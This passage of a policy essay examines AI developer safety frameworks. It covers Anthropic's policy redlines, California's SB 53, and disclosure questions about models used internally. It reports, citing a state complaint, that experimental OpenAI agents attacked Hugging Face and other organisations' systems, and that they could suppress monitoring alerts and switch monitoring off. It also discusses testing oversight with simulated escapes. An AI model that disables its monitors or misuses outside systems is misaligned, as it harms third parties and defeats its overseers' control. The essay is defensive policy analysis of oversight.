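Anthropic already publishes redlines for most revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, though not for the large one that produced version 3.0. Zhu examined the next revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries clearly identified only three. But the redline also marked six editorial edits, such as a new date, and didn't show which changes mattered or whether they strengthened or weakened the policy. In a revision with 86 material changes, a reader could still miss the important one, so a list of changes that labels each as strengthening or weakening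 the policy would be more useful.

Developers could list their material changes with little effort. The eight revisions averaged 49 such changes each, and the people who rewrote the document should know most of them. A company may call an important change editorial or describe a weakening as a clarification, but anyone with both versions could check. The law would therefore also have to require companies to keep old versions available. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts of its compliance framework, so readers can't verify the changes it reports. Developers also replaced nine files without a new version number or label, and two of those replacements contained material changes.

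The proposal could make some frameworks worse. If every loosened promise has to appear on a public list, a cautious lawyer may advise the company to make fewer precise promises. A regulator could limit this by requiring some figures in every framework, such as a minimum testing period, so that a company couldn't avoid the list by being vague.

Even a perfect list of changes may not stop a company from weakening a promise. Anthropic openly explained why it was dropping its unilateral pause pledge, and Meta stated that it was replacing "Do not release", but both still went ahead. Listing changes would let employees, customers and regulators object while a change is new, without having to compare two long documents line by line. Whether the company reverses the change depends on what those groups can do to the company.

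### Models used only inside the company

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it makes a model available for outsiders to use. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, so the requirement did not cover them. For internal use, the state receives only a confidential summary of the company's own risk assessments. A list of changed promises would not have shown how OpenAI was running those models either.

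Charnock and colleagues propose more specific questions about the models a developer uses for sensitive internal work. They would ask how long a model typically works without a person steering it, and what share of its changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews. They would also ask which uses the company forbids, who has access, and whether the company has tried to get the model to fool its monitors. They suggest providing capability test results after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

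These questions are better than a general request for a risk summary, because a regulator can compare the answers from one quarter to the next. If models that used to run unsupervised for minutes now run for days, the regulator knows what to ask about. The questions also concern safeguards that a developer can improve fairly easily, for example by reviewing more changes or restricting access. It might do so simply because it has to report the figure, as the water operators seem to have done when they had to publish their violations.

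Here too, Charnock and colleagues would keep the details for regulators or trusted outsiders. Customers and employees would see too little to react, so the regulator would have to act. SB 53 already gives California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential channel, so the state could adopt these questions without creating a new one.

The harder problem is that a developer may not know the true answers to the questions on a disclosure form. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's agents were already misusing other organisations' systems when the company assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. If OpenAI believed those assurances, it would have made the same mistake on a quarterly form. The Associated Press reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company could suppress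 monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

A useful disclosure duty would therefore need someone to test the developer's answers. An inspector could run a harmless simulated escape without telling the monitoring team and record how long the team took to notice. A delay of four days would undermine a developer's claim that its oversight is constant. A regulator could repeat the test three months later to see whether the delay had shortened.
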